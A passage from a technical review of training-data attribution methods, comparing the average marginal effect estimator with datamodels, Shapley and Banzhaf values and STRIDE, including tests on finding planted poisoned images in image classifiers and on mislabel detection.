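A planted attack is a favourable case for AME because a few sources cause the whole behaviour. To test AME without an attack, Lin and colleagues took about 10,000 ImageNet images from ten classes, trained roughly 2,700 subset models and examined 40 correct and 40 incorrect predictions. The usual choice of λ selected few images or none, so they switched to the λ with the lowest cross-validation error. Many of the selected images resemble the test image in colour, blur or texture, and some show the same place at another time or from another angle. These selections are plausible, but there are no known correct answers to check them against, and a simple nearest-neighbour search would also return similar images.

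The researchers ran a harder test on the 39 ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. For four of these, all correctly classified, LASSO did not converge within an hour, possibly because no sparse solution exists. For the others, they removed the training images LASSO had selected and retrained the model six times. This lowered the average confidence in the original prediction, though the predicted label often stayed the same. Removing random images of the same class did not lower the average confidence.

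The selected images affect the prediction but often don't fully explain it. Lin and colleagues say they expected this, since the method picks out only the strongest contributors and the rest of the class still supports the prediction. Assuming sparsity is risky for this kind of prediction.

### Estimating Shapley values

Lin and colleagues tested the Shapley estimator on two problems small enough that the correct answer is known or nearly known. One is the earlier example with three key sources. The other uses 1,000 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Ten of the images have a white square and the label 0, and the utility is the share of test images with the square that the model misclassifies. Computing the exact Shapley values for this problem is infeasible, so the reference values are estimates from random sampling with about four million utility evaluations.

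With few evaluations, the AME regression came closer to the reference than the other methods tested, which included group testing, compressive permutation sampling, and KernelSHAP, a widely used estimator that fits a weighted regression with constraints. On MNIST, KernelSHAP became slightly more accurate than the AME regression, but only after more than 50,000 evaluations. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the small non-zero values of the clean images.

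A variant of KernelSHAP that first uses LASSO to filter out unimportant sources matched the AME at small sample sizes. Its error grew with more evaluations, apparently because the filter dropped one of the ten poisoned images. When the task was only to find the poisoned images with 1,024 evaluations, this variant and the AME tied for first. The AME's advantage over sparse methods is therefore less clear than its advantage over methods that ignore sparsity. Both problems were also designed to be very sparse, and the MNIST comparison was run only once.

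*One Sample Fits All* (Li and Yu, 2024) lists the AME estimator as able to approximate only some of the scores in the family that includes the Shapley and Banzhaf values. The exact Shapley value is not among them, which is why the tests above cut off both ends of the range of p. Li and Yu's own estimator can approximate every score in the family without assuming sparsity, and it needs on the order of N log N evaluations for the Shapley value.

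### Tests by other researchers

Other groups have mostly tested the AME on a different task, finding mislabelled examples by their effect on overall accuracy, and the results are poor. In *Data-OOB*, Kwon and Zou (2023) changed 10% of the labels in twelve datasets and computed AMEs from 800 decision trees, without knockoffs. They split the scores into two clusters and flagged the lower one as mislabelled. The AME's F1-score, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1, was between 0.06 and 0.12. Flagging every example would give 0.18. Data Shapley scored between 0.23 and 0.94 on the training sets of 1,000 examples, and Kwon and Zou's own method scored between 0.30 and 0.96.

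The immediate cause is that LASSO set most of the scores to exactly zero, so most examples are tied and cannot be ranked. The test also used far fewer models than the method needs. Of the 10,000 examples, 1,000 are mislabelled, so even with c = 8 the method would need about 106,000 models, and the test used 800. The LASSO theorem does not apply below about 3,300 models. The correctly labelled examples also affect accuracy, so the true scores are not sparse.

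*OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared eleven methods on training sets of 1,000 examples, using 1,000 models for the AME. Kwon and Zou are coauthors, so this is not a fully independent check. The AME again did about as well as random scores at finding wrong labels and examples with noise added to their features. But it was among the best at finding helpful examples. When Jiang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring examples first, accuracy fell faster with the AME than with most other methods.

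This result seems to conflict with Kwon and Zou's finding that removing examples by AME was like removing them at random, but they removed the lowest-scoring examples first. If a few examples have positive scores and most have zero, starting with the highest scores removes the helpful examples right away, while starting with the lowest soon means choosing at random among the zeros. Both results are consistent with AME identifying a few strong contributors and providing little information about the other examples.

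How the mislabelled examples are identified from the scores may also matter. *Data Valuation by Fusing Global and Local Statistical Information* (2024) repeats that the AME is poor at this task, but presents a competitive method adapted from it. That method consistently beat other Shapley-based methods when the scores were split into three clusters, but fell behind some of them when the scores were split into two. None of these tests repeats the original experiment, in which a handful of planted sources cause one wrong prediction, so they limit where the AME is useful without contradicting Lin and colleagues' findings.

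## How the AME compares with other methods that use random subsets

The method most similar to the AME appeared the same year in *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022). *Datamodels* also trained models on random subsets and ran LASSO on the record of which examples each subset contained, but used the regression to predict what a model would output for one test input after training on any given subset. A datamodel's weights matter because they make that prediction accurate. The AME starts from a definition of a source's effect and uses regression only to estimate it.

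### Datamodels

The datamodel for one test image has the form

predicted output = θ₀ + Σ θₙ · (1 if example n is in the subset, 0 if not)

Every subset has the same size, a fixed fraction of the training set. The output is the margin, the model's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for a wrong class. A positive margin means the model answered correctly. Ilyas and colleagues preferred the margin to confidence because its noise is close to a normal distribution, which suits least squares. They chose the LASSO penalty λ that best predicted the outputs of held-out subset models.

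*Datamodels* used 300,000 CIFAR-10 models, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 training images. A machine with eight graphics cards could train 40,000 of these a day, or all of them in seven and a half days. The paper also used 2.85 million models trained on random subsets containing 10%, 20% or 75% of the images. The largest AME experiment that trained models from scratch on CIFAR-10 used about 12,500.

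For new random halves of the training set, the correlation between the predicted margin and the true one (averaged over 100 models per subset) was above 0.99. In a harder test, Ilyas and colleagues removed chosen sets of 10 to 1,280 images from the full training set, which is twice as large as any subset these datamodels were fitted to. They retrained 20 times for each set and compared the average change in margin with the sum of the removed images' weights. The correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a collection of satellite images. These figures pool small and large removals, so they partly reflect the fact that removing more images changes the margin more.

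The LASSO penalty helps even when there are more models than training images. Without it, 300,000 models gave worse predictions than 10,000 models with a well-chosen λ. But the choice of output mattered more than the choice of estimator. With 100,000 models, the difference in means had a rank correlation of 0.05 with the actual outputs when the output was whether the model was right, and 0.21 when it was the margin. Using LASSO with the margin raised the correlation to 0.32. The AME experiments used confidence, which barely changes once it is high, so the margin might be a better utility for the AME too.

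### Where the two methods meet

If every subset has p = 0.5, then v is 4, and the AME's coding becomes +1 for a source that is present and −1 for one that is absent. The regression coefficient is half the AME. Lemma 1 of the datamodels paper is the counterpart for subsets of exactly half the data. It takes least squares without a penalty, with the same ±1 coding, and relates the coefficients w to the difference in means

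dₙ = P(correct | n in the subset) − P(correct | n not in the subset)

As the number of models grows, (1 + 2/N)·w − d/2 goes to zero.

If the variables were uncorrelated, each coefficient would be the average product of variable and outcome, which is exactly dₙ/2. In subsets of fixed size, they are almost uncorrelated. Including one source leaves slightly less room for the others, so each pair has a correlation of −1/(N − 1). Accounting for this correlation gives a factor of N/(N − 1), not the printed 1 + 2/N, but both are practically 1 for 50,000 images.

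If each source is included independently with probability p = 0.5, the difference in means is the AME. If each subset instead contains exactly half the sources, a subset with source n has one fewer of the other sources, so the difference in means measures the effect of having source n in place of an average other source. This differs slightly from the AME, but the discrepancy is negligible when few of 50,000 sources matter, because the average source then has almost no effect.

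Apart from the penalty and the small discrepancy, an AME over several values of p is therefore an average of datamodels fitted at different subset sizes.

### How many images an ordinary prediction depends on

The number of models the AME needs depends on k, the number of sources that matter, and datamodels provide some evidence of how large k is when there is no attack. For each of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, Ilyas and colleagues removed the training images with the largest weights, in steps from 10 to 1,280, and estimated how many had to be removed before retrained models were wrong on average. Removing 250 or fewer was enough for about half of the test images (fewer than 200 in their paper's introduction), and removing fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth. Retraining confirmed that more than 90% of these estimates were upper bounds on the number needed.

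With k = 200, Lin and colleagues' formula M = c·k·log₂N gives 25,000 to 150,000 models for the range of c in their tests. They used about 12,500 models to examine ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. That was probably too few, which would help explain why removing the selected images often left the predicted label unchanged.

Even 200 may be too low for k, because the removals only had to push the margin below zero, and many other images could still have small effects. Planted attacks are an easier case. When Ilyas and colleagues relabeled chosen images instead of removing them, 35 were enough to flip half of the predictions.

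### One inclusion probability or several

Lin and colleagues list datamodels among the methods that use a single inclusion probability and "thus cannot explain results in all scenarios". Ilyas and colleagues agree that no single subset size is best for everything, but they fit a separate datamodel at each size. They suggest that small subsets reveal the effects of large groups of similar images, while large subsets reveal the effects of a few unusual images. In large subsets, a large group is redundant in the same way as the planted images. In a simulation with linear regression, small subsets were best for detecting features shared by many examples, and large subsets were best for rarer features.

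Wang and Jia, by contrast, recommend a single value, p = 0.5, which gives the Banzhaf value. Lin and colleagues tested this value on planted data:

| Test | Recall at p = 0.5 | c | Recall with several p | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50 images, from scratch | 3.2% | 8 | 54.4% | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 images, warm-started | 1.8% | 12 | 87.1% | 24 |
| EMNIST | 7.8% | 16 | 78.9% | 16 |

Precision at p = 0.5 was 100% in all three tests, but the method found almost nothing. The EMNIST row compares equal numbers of models, while in both CIFAR-10 rows the runs at p = 0.5 used half as many. That difference alone is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

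Other values of p also worked in some tests and failed in others. With training from scratch, p = 0.2 did well on EMNIST and on the attack with 50 planted images, but not on the one with 20. With warm-starting, p = 0.01 did better than larger values. Using the whole grid often beat the best single value. However, each single-p regression apparently used only the grid experiment's models with that p (about a quarter of the total for training from scratch), so the comparison favours the grid.

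A simplified attack shows why the best p varies so much. Suppose the attack works if at least 10 of the planted images are in the training subset and fails otherwise. One planted image then makes a difference only when exactly nine of the others are present. With 50 planted images, the probability of this is

C(49, 9) · p⁹ · (1 − p)⁴⁰

where C(49, 9) is the number of ways to choose nine images from 49. The table gives this marginal effect, and the same quantity for 20 planted images.

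| p | 10 of 50 needed | 10 of 20 needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| 0.4 | 0.0007 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.000004 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | about 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | about 0 | 0.001 |
| AME on the grid | 0.035 | 0.063 |

With 50 planted images, p = 0.5 does not work. There is less than a 4% chance that the attack fails in even one of the 12,500 models trained at that value, so the regression almost certainly has no failed attacks to learn from. With 20 planted images, p = 0.5 is the best value in the table and p = 0.2 is poor. The grid is never the best choice, but it gives a usable score in both cases, which helps when the number of planted images is unknown.

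Wang and Jia's argument for p = 0.5 is about noise. They call two sources distinguishable if, at every subset size, one adds at least τ more to the utility on average than the other. A score's safety margin is the smallest disturbance of the utilities that could reverse the ranking of some distinguishable pair. They measure the disturbance as the length of a vector with one entry for each of the 2^N subsets. The safety margins are:

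- leave-one-out effect: τ
- Shapley value: less than τ·(N − 1)
- Banzhaf value: τ·2^(N/2 − 1), the largest of any semivalue

With 20 sources, these come to 1, 13 and 512 times τ. The Banzhaf value does best because a disturbance does the most harm on the subsets with the most weight, and the Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally. Its rankings were also more stable in the CIFAR-10 test, with a correlation of 0.856 between runs, compared with 0.038 for Shapley rankings. Stable rankings were not always more useful, though. The Banzhaf value was the best of seven scores at finding wrong labels on only six of 13 datasets.

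The theorem does not contradict the poisoning tests. In subsets that contain nearly all the data, a planted image and a clean one both add nothing, so they are not distinguishable for any τ above zero and the theorem does not apply to them. It covers only signals that exist at every subset size, and the signal Lin and colleagues are looking for exists only at some. Wang and Jia also acknowledge that their guarantee assumes worst-case noise, which may be too pessimistic when the source of the noise is known.

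The Banzhaf value is also easier to estimate. A plain difference in means estimates it correctly, and Wang and Jia prove that this is true of no other semivalue, whatever the distribution of subsets. Estimating every Banzhaf value to within ε this way takes on the order of log N/ε² models, with no sparsity assumption. For k equal contributors with a score of 1/k each, ε has to be around 1/(2k), so the number of models grows as k² log N. The LASSO bound grows at the same rate once its error is small enough to be informative. LASSO's better results in experiments are therefore a stronger reason to use it than the k log N rate.

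### Sparse effects without retraining

Thousands of training runs are unaffordable for a large language model. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, keep the sparse regression but avoid the retraining:

1. Assign each training example to the same number of randomly chosen subsets.
2. For each subset, fit a small "steering operator" that reads the internal activations of the unchanged model and corrects its output. The correction should improve predictions on the subset's examples and leave other predictions nearly unchanged.
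3. For a new query, apply each operator in turn and record how much the model's loss on the query changes.
4. Run LASSO on these changes to find the examples that account for them.

The operators are trained together, with an extra penalty when their effects do not add up across overlapping subsets, because the last step assumes that these effects add up.

The theory behind the design resembles the AME's. Dagli and colleagues prove that about k log(N/k) subsets, up to a constant factor, are enough to recover k non-zero effects among N examples exactly if the effects are additive and the assignment spreads every small group of examples over many different subsets. Their largest experiment has 11.4 million examples and 1,000 subsets, and k log(N/k) is about 617 there for k = 50.

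The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is a standard test of attribution methods. To compute it for a query, one trains real models on fresh random subsets and predicts each model's output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in its subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, usually averaged over many queries. In tests of pre-training data attribution on language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, STRIDE had the highest LDS of the methods tested and was over 12 times faster than the strongest alternatives.

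The LDS depends on the size of the test subsets. In the 10-of-50 attack, nearly all models trained on half the data give the same output, so the score could not be used to check whether a method had found the planted images. The LDS also puts an AME averaged over several values of p at a disadvantage, because the best linear predictor at one p uses only the AME for that p.

In one STRIDE experiment, Dagli and colleagues instead let each example enter each subset independently at random, as the AME does, and the LDS consistently fell. But this change also made the subsets denser, so independence may not have caused the drop. STRIDE's regression also codes presence as 1 and absence as 0, without a constant term, which makes the variables overlap heavily when subsets are dense. The AME's coding avoids this overlap.

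The AME could use a regular design by assigning each source to a fixed number of randomly chosen subsets at each p, independently of the other sources. Sources would still be included in each subset independently of one another, which the proof that the coefficients equal the AME requires. The gain would probably be small with thousands of models, because the number of subsets containing a source already varies little. Among 3,125 models at p = 0.2, a source appears in 625 on average, with a standard deviation of about 22.

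### Sources that work together or replace each other

Datamodels, the AME and STRIDE all give each source a single number. Ilyas and colleagues admit that they have little reason to expect a linear formula to describe how a neural network trains, however well it predicts. Such a formula can miss, for example, that a behaviour appears only if sources A and B are both in the training data, or that either one is enough.

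| Score of source A | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal effect at p | p | 1 − p |
| AME on the grid | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 1 | 0 |

Deleting A stops the behaviour in the first case and changes nothing in the second, but the AME, Shapley and Banzhaf scores are the same in both. A user who wants to remove the behaviour therefore can't tell from these scores whether deleting A will work.

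The score for a pair of sources, U(A and B) − U(A) − U(B) + U(neither), would be 1 when both sources are needed and −1 when either is enough. But 50,000 images form about 1.25 billion pairs, and Lin and colleagues reject scores for groups of sources because there would be too many to estimate.

A check that takes less compute is to estimate the effect separately at each p. When both sources are needed, the effect of A rises from 0.2 to 0.8 across the grid, and when either is enough, it falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The stored AME models are enough for this, although each estimate would use only about a quarter of them.
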